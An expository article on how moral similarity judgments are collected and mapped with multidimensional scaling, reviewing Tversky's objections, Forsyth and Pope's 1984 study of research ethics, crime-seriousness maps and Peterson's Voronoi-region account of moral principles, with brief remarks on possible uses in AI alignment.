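# Moral similarity judgments: how they are measured and whether they could help to align AI

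## How similarity ratings become a map of moral cases

In a moral similarity judgment, a person says how alike two moral cases are. Each case is a short description of an act or a choice, such as a nurse lying to a dying patient or a town letting a firm drill for gas under people's houses. Researchers collect these judgments for the pairs in a set of cases and use a statistical procedure to place the cases as points on a map, with similar cases close together. Psychologists have drawn such maps since at least 1984, mostly to find out which features of an act people attend to when they think about right and wrong. Some philosophers have asked whether moral principles occupy regions of such a map. More recently, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, have asked whether the same data could help to teach or test a machine. Most of the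 evidence comes from small sets of cases, judged mostly by students and American internet users.

A verdict, meaning a judgment of how right or wrong a single case is, does not show what a person takes the case to be an example of. Suppose two people both think it wrong for a cyclist to take a banned drug before a race, but one sees it as similar to cheating in an exam and the other as similar to taking heroin. The first will probably want the cyclist to lose the medal and the second will want the cyclist to get help, and they are likely to disagree about new cases too. If like cases deserve like treatment, as Aristotle held, then a person's similarity judgments can be used to guess which cases that person expects others to treat alike. The human data used to train AI systems usually consist instead of preference comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two outputs or actions.

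### Collecting the judgments

The simplest method is to show people two cases and ask them to rate how similar they are on a numerical scale from "very dissimilar" to "very similar". A set of n cases contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. In one study, 475 engineering students in Texas rated all 45 pairs from a set of ten cases. Twenty cases make 190 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950, which is too many for one person to rate in a sitting. Researchers who want large sets must therefore either change the task or divide the pairs among many people, in which case no single person's ratings produce a whole map.

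Card sorting is the common alternative. People get each case on a card and put similar cards into the same pile. Böhm and Pfister (2015), in *How people explain their own and others' behavior*, gave 50 psychology students 20 cards describing everyday behaviours and events, such as telling a friend a lie, failing a driving test and winning a lottery. They measured the similarity of two cards by counting the students who had put both in one pile. Each student could sort the cards once instead of rating all 190 pairs. But one person's piles show only whether they grouped two cards together, not how similar they found them. If half the students group a pair, it scores 25, whether everyone finds the two cards moderately alike or half find them nearly identical and the rest see no connection.

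In the odd-one-out task, people see three cases and pick the one that fits least. Picking C implies that A and B are more alike than either is to C. A pair's similarity is the share of trials containing both cases in which people pick the third. People don't use a numerical scale, so it doesn't matter if one person's 5 is another person's 3. But ten cases form 120 triples and twenty form 1,140, so there are even more combinations to cover than with pairs.

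Whatever the task, researchers usually don't define "similar". Böhm and Pfister regard this as a strength because people then rely on the attributes most salient to them, not on ones the researcher suggested. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, a survey of how methods from cognitive science apply to AI, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) also describe the notion as ambiguous by design. But the ambiguity makes ratings of moral cases harder to interpret. Two cases can be alike in how bad they are, in the rule they break, in who gets hurt, or just in both taking place in a hospital, and a rating alone doesn't show which similarity the person had in mind. Asking people to judge "from a moral point of view" excludes the shared setting, if they follow the instruction, but any of the other three similarities could still explain the rating.

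### From ratings to points

Multidimensional scaling turns the table of pairwise judgments into a map. It places each item as a point so that the distances between points match the rated dissimilarities as closely as possible. When the items are moral cases, the result is a moral map.

The researcher starts by averaging the ratings for each pair over all judges and turning likeness into unlikeness. On a scale from 1 to 7, subtracting the average from 8 will do, so that a pair with an average similarity of 6.5 gets a dissimilarity of 1.5. Next comes a decision about the number of dimensions, say two. The computer then gives every case a starting position and works out the distance between each pair of points by Pythagoras' theorem. For cases i and j, with coordinates x on each dimension s, the distance is

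dᵢⱼ = √ Σₛ (xᵢₛ − xⱼₛ)²

It compares these distances with the dissimilarities, moves the points to improve the fit slightly, and repeats until no small move improves the fit.

Since ratings have no natural unit, the program may rescale the dissimilarities before it compares them with the distances. Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw (2022), in *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R*, set out how much freedom it can have. Ratio scaling lets it multiply all dissimilarities by one number. Interval scaling lets it add a constant as well, and ordinal scaling requires only that it keep their order. The misfit that remains is the stress:

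stress = √ [ Σ (d̂ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² ]

Here d̂ᵢⱼ is the rescaled dissimilarity of cases i and j, dᵢⱼ is their distance on the map, and both sums run over all pairs. A stress of zero means a perfect fit.

Three cases with dissimilarities AB = 3, AC = 4 and BC = 5 fit exactly on a plane, as the corners of a right-angled triangle, but they don't fit on a line. B and C are furthest apart, so A should lie between them and BC should equal AB plus AC, but that sum is 7 and BC is 5. The best compromise spreads the surplus of 2 evenly over the three pairs, shortening AB to 7/3 and AC to 10/3 and lengthening BC to 17/3. Multiplying the dissimilarities by the factor that gives the best fit, about 0.973, changes them to 2.92, 3.89 and 4.87. The squared gaps between these numbers and the distances on the line add up to 1.30, and the squared distances add up to 48.67. Dividing the first sum by the second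 and taking the square root gives .163.

That figure is for ratio scaling. Interval scaling would let the program subtract 2 from every dissimilarity, and the resulting 1, 2 and 3 fit on a line with no stress. The type of scaling also affects stress in real data. Mair and colleagues scaled one table of correlations between eight intelligence-test items and got a stress of .227 with ratio scaling, .080 with interval scaling and .015 with ordinal scaling. Readers therefore can't learn much from a stress value unless they know which type of scaling produced it.

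The step-by-step shifting can also stop before it reaches the best map. Suppose the computer had started with B between A and C. Small shifts would then have led to a line on which AC is the longest distance, with a stress of about .33. The process would have ended there, because A and B would have to pass through each other before the fit could improve. The remedy is to run the procedure from many random starting positions and keep the map with the lowest stress. The gain is often trivial. With a hundred random starts, Mair and colleagues reduced the stress for a classic set of ratings of 12 countries from .2185 to .2178. A harder problem is that maps with nearly the same stress can be very different. In *The Choice of Initial Configurations in Multidimensional Scaling*, Borg and Mair (2017) used simulations to show that many maps can fit the same data excellently and still differ substantially.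 They recommend choosing the map that is easiest to interpret among those with acceptable stress. This is sensible advice for exploring data, but it also lets researchers with a theory to defend choose the map that favors it.

### How many dimensions, and what the axes mean

An extra dimension never makes the best fit worse, so low stress alone cannot determine how many to use. Researchers look for the point at which further dimensions reduce stress only slightly, and ask whether the last one they added separates cases in a way they can interpret. In the card-sorting study of Böhm and Pfister, the stress was .175 in two dimensions and .06 in three. In two dimensions, unpleasant emotions such as fear of a dog were scattered among misdeeds such as lying to a friend; the third dimension separated the two groups. The number of cases also limits how many dimensions researchers can use. Borg (2020),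 in *Data Fit (Stress) vs. Model Fit (Recovery) in Multidimensional Scaling*, cites a rule of thumb that there should be more than four points for each dimension. By that rule, ten moral cases support two dimensions, and three dimensions need at least thirteen.

Similarity ratings constrain only the distances between cases on the map, and those distances stay the same if the map is rotated, mirrored or shifted. The horizontal axis therefore has no meaning without information from outside the map, and a researcher who names an axis only by looking at the cases at its ends is guessing. The usual way to find a meaningful direction is to collect separate ratings of each case, such as how much harm it does, and use regression to find the direction along which those ratings rise. Regression yields a direction for any property, so how good the label is depends on how much of the variance in those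 ratings is explained by position on the map. On a map of 60 mental states that Mair and colleagues drew from brain-scan data, position explained 44 percent of the variance in outside ratings of emotion but under 9 percent for ratings labelled "mind".

The freedom to rotate also complicates comparisons between two groups of people. Before comparing their maps, the researcher has to turn, mirror, shift and resize one to match the other as closely as possible, and this fitting inflates the apparent agreement. Borg compared pairs of random maps of ten points and found that their coordinates still correlated at .44 on average after the best fitting. Another common measure, the congruence coefficient, compares the distances directly and needs no rotation, but it averaged .83 for the same kind of random maps, where 1 is perfect agreement. A congruence of .85 between two countries' ten-case maps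 would therefore be almost no evidence that their judgments are similar.

### Testing a map against chance

Joseph Kruskal, who introduced this stress formula in 1964, offered some labels for its values: .20 was poor, .10 fair, .05 good and .025 excellent. Mair and colleagues object that people have applied the labels mechanically, although stress grows with the number of points. A better yardstick is the stress that random numbers produce. Borg scaled a thousand tables of random dissimilarities for each of several set sizes. With interval scaling in two dimensions the results were these:

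| Cases | Pairs | Average stress of random data | Stress that only 5% of random tables fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | .138 | .075 |
| 10 | 45 | .236 | .204 |
| 20 | 190 | .318 | .304 |
| 30 | 435 | .349 | .342 |
| 100 | 4,950 | .398 | .397 |

A stress of .15 is slightly worse than noise when there are six cases. With twenty cases it is far better than noise.

High stress need not mean a bad map, either. Borg also ran simulations in which he knew the true positions of the points, added errors to the distances between them and then scaled the result. With 20 points, and errors about as variable as the true distances, the average stress was .182, close to what Kruskal called "poor". Yet the recovered positions correlated at .92 with the true ones. Each additional point adds a distance to every other point, and the errors in these distances partly cancel out. But adding points only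 starts to help once there are about ten of them, and some studies of moral cases have only that many in total.

To test a map against random data, a researcher typically checks whether its stress is at least two standard deviations below the random average. Mair, Borg and Rusch (2016), in *Goodness-of-Fit Assessment in Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding*, consider this a low bar, since almost any real data contain some structure, and emphasize permutation tests instead. The researcher keeps the actual dissimilarities but reassigns them at random among the pairs, scales the shuffled table, records the stress, and repeats this several hundred times. The p-value is the share of shuffled tables that fit at least as well as the real one. A small p-value means that the fit depends on which dissimilarity belongs to which pair, so the map reflects more than the general spread of the ratings.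 A two-dimensional map of nine measures of managers' performance, with a stress of .241, failed the test when Mair and colleagues applied it, with a p-value of .294.

Neither test shows that the map would stay the same with slightly different cases or respondents. To check this, researchers leave out one case at a time and see whether the others keep their positions, or they resample their respondents with replacement and see how far each point moves.

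### One map for everyone, stretched for each person

Averaging can produce a map that belongs to nobody. If half the judges group cases by how much harm they do and the other half by whether somebody lied, the averaged map will show both dimensions, though no individual used both. Individual differences scaling, which J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published in 1970, is an attempt to keep the shared map without losing the people. It gives everyone one common arrangement of points and lets each person stretch or shrink its dimensions. In one common way of writing it, person k has a weight wₖₛ for each dimension s, and the distance between cases i and j for that person is

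dᵢⱼ(k) = √ Σₛ [wₖₛ (xᵢₛ − xⱼₛ)]²

The weights can change which cases count as neighbours. For example, case P might be at the origin of the shared map, with case Q three units away along the first dimension and case R four units away along the second. For someone with weights of 1 and 1, P is closer to Q. For someone with weights of 2 and 0.5, Q is six units away and R is two, so P is closer to R. If both people hold that like cases deserve like treatment, they will treat P differently even though they share a map.

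Each person's stretching works along particular axes, so the shared map can't be rotated freely. Rotating it would change the effect of each person's stretching and would normally make the fit worse. This gives some reason to think that the axes of an individual differences solution reflect how people actually vary, which an ordinary map's axes don't offer, although a researcher still has to interpret them. The method also yields a stress value for each person. A high value means that no amount of stretching can reproduce that person's judgments, for instance because they sort the cases by a consideration that is not on the shared map. The method cannot give such a person a separate map, and a researcher who looks only at the group map may never notice that one is missing.

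### Tversky's objection

All of this assumes that similarity behaves like distance, which the psychologist Amos Tversky denied in *Features of Similarity* (1977). He began with three rules that every distance obeys: no item is further from itself than from another item, the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and going through a third point is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality). He then gave examples in which human judgments seem to break these rules.

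His best evidence is that similarity judgments can depend on direction. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Two further groups of 77 students rated 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders, and on average they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. His evidence against the triangle inequality was an example rather than an experiment. Jamaica is like Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was like Russia because both were communist, but Jamaica and Russia are hardly alike. Moral examples are easy to make up. A man who lies to his wife about gambling debts resembles a factory owner who lies about a chemical leak, and the factory owner resembles a driver who speeds past a school, but the gambler and the driver have little in common.

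Tversky also argued that similarity depends on what else is in view. Asked whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49 percent of one group chose Sweden and 36 percent Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14 percent and Hungary rose to 60. His own proposal did without space altogether. It treats each item as a set of features, A for item a and B for item b, and computes

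S(a,b) = θ f(A∩B) − α f(A−B) − β f(B−A)

The function f measures how salient a set of features is. Shared features raise the similarity, features that only one item has lower it, and θ, α and β set how much each group counts. If people weigh the features of the item they are asked about more heavily than those of the item they compare it with, α exceeds β, which produces the asymmetry.

How much this damages moral maps depends on which rule is broken. Asymmetry is the smallest concern. Tversky expected it to disappear when the question has no direction, as in "how similar are these two cases to each other?", and he called symmetry a useful approximation in many settings. Studies that ask about two cases jointly are therefore fairly safe from asymmetry, and a researcher can check for it by reversing the order of the cases for half the judges.

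The triangle inequality is harder to test, because adding a large enough constant to all dissimilarities makes any violation disappear, and interval scaling allows such a constant. Dissimilarities of 2, 2 and 7 break the rule, but adding 3 to each gives 5, 5 and 10, which obey it. To get around this, Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, used the psychologist Roger Shepard's law that similarity falls off exponentially with distance. Under that law, the triangle inequality implies that the similarity of A and C can never be lower than the similarity of A and B multiplied by that of B and C, with all three on a scale from 0 to 1. They had several hundred people recruited online rate triplets chosen to break this rule. Random answers would break it 25 percent of the time. For Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, 41 percent of people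 broke it, and for razor, knife and fork, 59 percent did. Overall, 4 of the 19 country triplets and 10 of the 21 others showed significantly more violations than chance. It remains unknown how common violations are among items that weren't chosen to produce them, and the test is valid only if Shepard's law holds.

Yearsley and colleagues review the answers that defenders of spatial models have given. Carol Krumhansl suggested that people compare two items only on the dimensions the items share, so Cuba and Russia can be close in a political subspace but far apart overall. Robert Nosofsky's model lets attention stretch some dimensions and shrink others from one comparison to the next, much as individual differences scaling does from one person to the next. Yearsley and colleagues reply that nothing in these models predicts which subspace or weights people will use, so the models can explain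 judgments only after the fact. That criticism seems right, and it matters for moral cases, where we would like to predict when attention will shift from, say, deceit to danger.

The evidence on context has weakened since 1977. In the Austria question, people who think a Nordic country is the best match have one option when the list includes Poland and two when it includes Norway. Adding Norway splits their votes, so Sweden loses support even if nobody's sense of similarity has changed. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated Tversky's experiments with larger samples and plans registered beforehand. They found an average effect of 4.75 percent, but no sign of an effect when they ruled out vote-splitting by having people rank the options. Vote-splitting can't explain one of Tversky's results, because it rests on ratings. People rated pairs of neighbouring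 countries as more alike when the list mixed European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent. The difference was only just significant. If it is real, a moral map depends on which cases are included, and adding a few murders to a list of petty frauds could draw the frauds closer together.

Researchers still dispute whether similarity should be modeled as distance. *The Limited Place in Cognitive Space* criticizes models that do this and objects that they continue to dominate psychology and neuroscience. Ku and colleagues point out that Tversky's argument is also relevant to AI systems that represent information as vectors, or lists of numbers. A language model's embedding of a text is such a vector, and the distance between two embeddings is the same in both directions, even if people's similarity judgments depend on which text is compared to which.

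## An early study: the ethics of psychological experiments, 1984

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists argued about whether some of their own best-known experiments were ethical. In *Ethical Ideology and Judgments of Social Psychological Research*, Forsyth and Pope (1984) used similarity ratings to find out which features people consider when judging such experiments, and whether people with different moral outlooks consider different features. In their study, 24 students compared 15 research projects, two at a time.

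### Four ethical ideologies

Forsyth classifies people by their answers to a questionnaire with two scales of ten items each. The idealism scale measures how firmly they believe that good results never require harming anyone. One of its items is "It is never necessary to sacrifice the welfare of others." The relativism scale measures how much they doubt that any moral rules hold everywhere. High and low scores on the two scales give four combinations, which Forsyth calls ethical ideologies. They lead to different views on whether researchers may deceive the people they study:

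- *Situationists* score high on both scales. They judge each case by its circumstances, and accept deception only if it is needed for a good result and the risk of harm is small.
- *Absolutists* score high on idealism and low on relativism. They condemn deception because it breaks rules of honesty and fairness.
- *Subjectivists* score low on idealism and high on relativism. They regard morality as a personal matter and draw no general conclusion about deception.
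- *Exceptionists* score low on both. They think deception is generally wrong but allow it when there is no way around it.

Forsyth and Pope chose their 24 students from 157 who had filled in the questionnaire in introductory psychology classes at Virginia Commonwealth University. They looked for people about one standard deviation above or below the average on both scales, and selected 6 situationists, 5 absolutists, 6 subjectivists and 7 exceptionists. The study therefore compares a few people with high or low scores and leaves out those with middling scores.

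### The rating task

The moral cases were short descriptions of real studies. Forsyth and Pope picked 13 mainly because their procedures were controversial, and added two mild ones for comparison. In one study, people thought they were giving a stranger dangerous electric shocks. In another, volunteers played prisoners and guards in a simulated prison. A third took place in a public toilet, where a researcher's accomplice used a urinal either next to a man or further away while an observer secretly measured the man's urination. In one of the more harmless studies, a person memorized nonsense syllables.

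Each student rated all 105 pairs for "ethical similarity" on a scale from 1 to 9, and could look at the descriptions throughout. The students then rated every study on nine features, such as deception, invasion of privacy, possible physical harm and contribution to psychological knowledge. Finally, they said how far they agreed that each study was unethical. All this took about four hours. The descriptions covered what the researchers did rather than what they found, so the students could see the harms of a study more easily than its benefits.

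### Four maps instead of one

Forsyth and Pope first tried individual differences scaling, with one shared map for all 24 students, but it didn't work. The stress stayed high however many dimensions they allowed, the solution kept shifting as the program ran, and the dimensions hardly correlated with the ratings of the nine features. They concluded that students with different ideologies rely on different considerations, rather than just weighting the same ones differently, and they drew a separate map for each of the four ideologies.

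They tried two to five dimensions for each group and stopped where a further dimension did little to improve the fit, also taking into account whether they could interpret the result:

| Ideology | Students | Dimensions | Stress | Variance in similarity ratings explained | Meanings given to the dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situationists | 6 | 4 | .16 | 70% | costs and benefits; upset; harm; informed consent |
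| Absolutists | 5 | 3 | .17 | 76% | potential costs; psychological harm; risky or safe procedures |
| Subjectivists | 6 | 3 | .21 | 60% | potential harm; scientific legitimacy; invasiveness |
| Exceptionists | 7 | 4 | .17 | 56% | consequences; scientific legitimacy; size of costs; deception |

The paper's abstract lists three factors behind people's judgments: harm to subjects, manipulative or illegitimate procedures, and the ratio of benefits to risks. These summarize the 14 dimensions in the table. No group's map had those three dimensions.

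The fit is not impressive. As a rule of thumb, a map needs more than four points for each dimension, so 15 cases support three dimensions but not four. The stress values are below the previous section's averages for random data, but those averages were for two dimensions and interval scaling. Forsyth and Pope used more dimensions and ordinal scaling, both of which lower stress even for random numbers. They also let the program separate tied ratings, and 105 ratings on a nine-point scale contain many ties. Random ratings might have fitted almost as well, and Forsyth and Pope report no test against chance.

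The poor fit of the shared map is also weaker evidence for different moral dimensions than Forsyth and Pope suggest. A shared map would fit badly if the students' ratings were noisy, which is likely after dozens of comparisons, or if the six situationists disagreed with each other as much as with the absolutists. Forsyth and Pope could have checked this by randomly splitting the 24 students into four groups, drawing a map for each, and seeing whether these maps differed less than those of the four ideologies. Without such a check, we can't say how much of the difference between the maps comes from ideology.

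### Naming the dimensions

To interpret each dimension, Forsyth and Pope correlated the positions of the 15 studies along it with the group's average ratings of each feature. With 15 studies, a correlation of .51 or stronger, positive or negative, is significant at the 5 percent level. There were 126 correlations (nine features for each of 14 dimensions), so about six should have reached that level by chance. Instead, 25 did, and six of those were .80 or stronger, which random positions would almost never produce. The maps therefore contain real information about how the students saw the studies, regardless of the stress values.

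Some of the dimensions' names are still questionable. The situationists' main dimension, which Forsyth and Pope interpret as weighing costs against benefits, correlated at −.93 with deception but only .30 with contribution to knowledge, the most obvious benefit of research. Its only significant positive correlation was with the subjects' consent, which is a safeguard rather than a benefit, so "deception" would have been a better name. For the exceptionists, only 3 of 36 correlations were significant, and none involved the dimensions named "consequences" and "deception". Forsyth and Pope write that ratings from a second group of 18 people generally confirmed their names for the dimensions, but they don't print those correlations.

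A deeper problem is that the researchers named the axes of ordinary maps, which can be rotated without changing the fit. Suppose two groups have the same map, on which studies differ in how much harm they risk and, independently, in whether the subjects consented. If the program aligns the first group's axes with harm and consent, a researcher will name them "harm" and "consent". If it rotates the second group's map by 45 degrees, one axis will run from harmful studies without consent to harmless studies with consent. A researcher might well call that axis "risky or safe procedures" and conclude that the groups think differently. Programs commonly place the first axis along the direction in which the points are most spread out, and with five to seven raters, a few unusual ratings could change that direction.

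The dimensions of different groups did overlap a good deal. The subjectivists' harm dimension correlated at .70 or more, in absolute value, with a dimension from each of the other three maps. Their legitimacy dimension correlated at .80 with the exceptionists' dimension of the same name. This second correlation is puzzling, because studies high on the subjectivists' dimension had informed consent, while studies high on the exceptionists' dimension manipulated people. Either the two groups saw the same studies very differently or there is a sign error. Rotating the maps to match as closely as possible before comparing them would have made the overlap easier to assess.

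### Similarity and verdicts

The maps predicted the verdicts well. A study's position on a group's map explained between 68 and 83 percent of the variance in that group's average verdicts, where random coordinates would explain less than 30 percent on average. One reason may be that the students judged ethical similarity partly by whether they disapproved of two studies equally. The situationists' main dimension correlated at −.84 with their verdicts, but their dimensions for harm and consent correlated at only −.03 and −.07. If these two dimensions are real, the situationists saw ethical differences between studies that they found equally acceptable, which their verdicts alone would not have revealed. However, these are the third and fourth dimensions of a map that has too few cases to support four.

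People with different ideologies also reached different verdicts. The absolutists were harsher than everyone else on 5 of the 15 studies, including the prison simulation. The situationists approved of the simulation, which Forsyth and Pope attributed to its benefits outweighing the distress it caused. The situationists condemned a study in which researchers gave members of a church youth group false evidence that the New Testament was a fraud. These findings fit the theory, but they are based on only five absolutists and six situationists.

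### The study from 1977

The theory of ethical ideologies grew out of an earlier project without similarity ratings. Schlenker and Forsyth (1977), in *On the Ethics of Psychological Research*, gave 132 high school students a description of Stanley Milgram's electric-shock obedience experiment. They gave 180 college students either the same description or one of an experiment that tested whether people would agree to commit a burglary for the government. They varied the reported results. Students thought the experiment a greater threat to the subjects' dignity and welfare if they were told that more of the subjects had obeyed. Their judgments did not differ by whether they were told that 10 or 40 percent of Milgram's subjects had become severely upset.

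The college students also answered 68 questions about ethics. A factor analysis of their answers produced the two scales that Forsyth later called idealism and relativism. Schlenker and Forsyth split the students at the average on each scale, which made four groups. Within each group, they correlated the students' verdicts with the students' opinions of the experiment's costs and benefits.

The results of the two studies were similar for absolutists, whose verdicts followed costs, and for situationists, who considered both costs and benefits. The results differed for exceptionists. In 1977 the verdicts of the 27 students in this group rose with how much they thought the researchers had learned (a correlation of .56) and had no significant relation to harm. In 1984 exceptionists' verdicts were most closely related to the dimension for the size of costs, which surprised Forsyth and Pope. Forsyth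 and Pope also write that subjectivists' verdicts in 1977 were more closely related to risks than to benefits. The original paper describes this group as balancing the two, and the group's verdicts correlated with benefits at least as strongly as with most costs.

The findings may disagree partly because the methods differed. Schlenker and Forsyth compared students' judgments of the same experiment, to see whether those who saw more benefit in it also judged it more ethical. Forsyth and Pope compared a group's judgments of different experiments, to see whether the group judged the ones in which it saw more benefit more favorably. A group can show one pattern without the other. For example, exceptionists might agree that the shock experiment is worse than the memory test because it harms people, yet differ over how bad it is because some of them value its results more.

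### Maps of crimes

Around the same time, researchers used similar methods to map how people perceive crimes, but found different dimensions. *Images Of Crime* (Forgas, 1980) identified four dimensions: concern, violence, commonness and intentionality. The map separated offences against people, property and public order, but was only loosely related to objective measures of the crimes' seriousness. These perceptions also depended on people's sex, personality and politics.

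Fishman, Kraus and Cohen (1986), in *Multidimensional Approach to the Problem of Crime Seriousness*, used card sorting with randomly selected respondents rather than relying on students. The respondents sorted crimes into piles, then ranked the crimes in each pile by severity. The researchers concluded that the offender's criminal intent and how badly somebody got hurt together explain how severe a crime seems.

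Harm matters in all these studies, but intent appears only on the maps of crimes. This difference is probably due more to the cases than to the judges. A dimension can only appear on a map if the cases differ along it, and every researcher in Forsyth and Pope's set acted deliberately and in the name of science. For the same reason, consent and scientific legitimacy may be important only for research. We can't tell from 15 experiments, most of them chosen for being controversial, which dimensions people would use for lies, thefts or broken promises.

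Judgments of seriousness alone can also reveal several dimensions. In 1927 Louis Thurstone had people compare offences in pairs and used their answers to place the offences on a single scale of seriousness, a method he set out in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*. *Exploring the Dimensions of Judged Offense Seriousness* (Gottfredson, 1981) tested whether one scale is enough, using ratings of 162 offences from 1,024 students at five institutions. Agreement on how serious the offences were accounted for only 31 percent of the variation. Gottfredson then looked for groups of offences on which students deviated from the average together. For example, students who were unusually harsh about one drug offence might be unusually harsh about the others. He split the students into random halves and found the same six groups in both, four of them nearly identical.

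Forsyth and Pope had too few students for a test like this, so we don't know whether even another 24 from the same university would have produced the same maps. A result that is stable in one year may also change later. Gottfredson compared his ratings for 29 offences with those from a study published in 1964, and the two sets correlated at only .57. The correlation rose to .83 when he left out four offences, three of which involved marijuana. Students had come to regard these as minor.

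## Peterson's proposal: moral principles as regions around clear cases

Forsyth and Pope used their maps to describe how students see psychological experiments. Martin Peterson, who held a chair in engineering ethics at Texas A&M University from 2014 to 2026, wants to use a map to work out what people should do. Peterson (2017) begins *Moralens geometri*, a Swedish summary of the book *The Ethics of Technology*, by criticizing how philosophers handle practical questions. Many of them rely on a short list of principles, such as the four that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed for medicine: respect people's autonomy, do no harm, do good and be just. When two principles conflict, the doctor has to "weigh" them, and Peterson objects that this metaphor becomes vague as soon as anyone tries to explain it.

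Casuistry, an older tradition, compares a difficult case with cases whose answers are clear, following Aristotle's principle that like cases should be treated alike. Peterson combines the two approaches by placing a new case under the principle of the clear case it most resembles. Ideally, that principle alone decides the new case. Peterson asks only which acts we have the strongest reasons to think right, given limited and sometimes unreliable information, not what makes right acts right in general.

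### Concepts as regions of a space

The geometry comes from Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University whose theory of concepts was not about ethics. *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) defines a conceptual space as one or more "quality dimensions", such as temperature, weight or pitch. As on a moral map, similar objects lie close together. The taste of walnut, for example, is closer to hazelnut than to popcorn.

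A concept is a region of such a space. Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, give the example of a child learning the word "bird". The child learns to recognize a few typical birds rather than memorizing a definition, and later counts a penguin as a bird because it is more like a crow than like a typical fish.

A few typical examples can divide up the whole space if every point is assigned to the nearest example. The boundaries then lie halfway between neighbouring examples. Mathematicians call the result a Voronoi tessellation and its pieces Voronoi regions. For example, if everyone in a country used the nearest post office, each post office would serve one Voronoi region. In Peterson's version, the points are moral cases, the typical examples are paradigm cases (cases that clearly fall under one principle), and each region contains the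 cases that a principle governs.

Gärdenfors usually starts with a known dimension, such as pitch, and then asks which things are similar. Peterson collects similarity ratings first and then looks for dimensions, so his map can contain only distinctions that the raters already make. Gärdenfors notes that children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass until they are about five. If people learn moral distinctions in a similar way, the map may place two cases close together that more perceptive raters would distinguish.

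### The five principles

Peterson proposes five principles for questions about technology. According to each of them, an option to which the principle applies is morally right only if it meets a condition:

- *Cost-benefit:* its benefits for everyone affected exceed its costs by at least as much as those of any alternative.
- *Precaution:* people take reasonable measures against threats that are uncertain but not negligible.
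- *Sustainability:* it does not cause significant long-term depletion of natural, social or economic resources.
- *Autonomy:* it does not make the people affected less independent, self-governing or free.
- *Fairness:* it does not create unfair inequalities among the people affected.

The paradigm case for the precautionary principle is the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which went ahead despite several warnings about leaks. For the cost-benefit principle it is a decision about which car safety improvements to make first, and for the autonomy principle it is China's censorship of the internet. Unlike the principles of Beauchamp and Childress, which hold only prima facie, Peterson's cannot be overridden by considerations outside the list.

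### The four steps

Lokhorst (2018), in a review titled *Martin Peterson*, quotes the instructions from the book. In short, they are:

1. Collect paradigm cases, in which there is little or no doubt about what to do and why.
2. For each one, find the principle that best accounts for the answer.
3. Compare all cases, clear and unclear, for moral similarity.
4. Divide the map into Voronoi regions around the paradigm cases.

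This procedure chooses the paradigm cases *ex ante*, before anyone draws the map. Peterson also allows an *ex post* procedure, which starts with ordinary cases to which people confidently apply a principle and averages their coordinates to locate the principle's paradigm case. There may be no actual case at that point. Lokhorst thinks the book contradicts itself because it starts from non-paradigmatic cases in one passage and from paradigm cases in the next. But the passages seem to describe these two procedures, which are presented as alternatives in Shea (2019), another review of *The Ethics of Technology*.

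The choice between them can change the result. Suppose an airline wants to keep flying a new aircraft while engineers investigate a sensor fault, and similarity ratings place this case at (3, 4) on a map. The positions below are invented:

| Clear case | Principle | Position | Distance from the aircraft case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* launch | Precaution | (0, 0) | 5 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | Precaution | (−5, −2) | 10 |
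| Safety improvements to cars | Cost-benefit | (9, 4) | 6 |
| Internet censorship in China | Autonomy | (3, 11) | 7 |

If *Challenger* is the only paradigm case for precaution, it is the paradigm case nearest to the aircraft, so the airline must take reasonable precautions. If we instead average the two precaution cases, the paradigm case for precaution moves to (−2.5, −1), 7.4 units from the aircraft. The car case is then nearest, so the airline should compare costs and benefits.

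Peterson also lets a principle have several paradigm cases of equal importance. The aircraft case then falls under precaution if we start from *Challenger* and under cost-benefit if we start from the nuclear phase-out. Peterson calls areas where this happens moral grey zones and holds that an act in them can be right to some degree and wrong to some degree. On this view, flying is partly right and partly wrong if it has the greatest net benefit but the airline has neglected reasonable precautions. The similarity ratings are the same in all three versions, so we can't use them to choose between the versions.

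### The three experiments

In the largest experiment the article describes, 583 of Peterson's students at Texas A&M compared ten cases in pairs, on a scale from 0 (fully alike from a moral point of view) to 7 (no moral similarity). Between 30 and 52 students rated each pair, and the table of averages lacks two of the 45 pairs, so the average student rated about two to four pairs. The standard deviation for each pair was about 1.0, which Peterson takes to show considerable agreement.

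Peterson drew the map with classical multidimensional scaling, which treats the ratings as distances. However, no map can exactly reproduce three of the published averages. Cases 5 and 7 are 0.9 apart and cases 5 and 8 are 2.5 apart, so by the triangle inequality cases 7 and 8 should be at most 3.4 apart, but their average is 4.4. Each pair has at least 30 ratings, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though a misprint is possible. This is the only violation of the triangle inequality in the table.

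The students also chose which of the five principles should apply to each case. For *Challenger*, 89.5 percent chose precaution. Peterson considers this as close to unanimity as one can get from students, because they don't always read the questions. The students disagreed much more about other cases.

Peterson then located the paradigm cases after the fact and checked whether each case lay in the region of the principle that most students had chosen for it. Eight of the ten did. The other two were precaution cases, which fell in the regions for sustainability and fairness. Peterson concludes that people judge moral similarity fairly coherently.

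This test was easy to pass. On Peterson's diagram, sustainability and fairness have one case each, which is its own paradigm case and so can't lie outside its region. Cost-benefit and autonomy have two cases each, with the paradigm case halfway between them, so both cases helped determine where the region would be. Only precaution had more than two cases, and two of its four were in the wrong place. The coherence is also only that of the group, because a student who rated three pairs doesn't have a map of their own.

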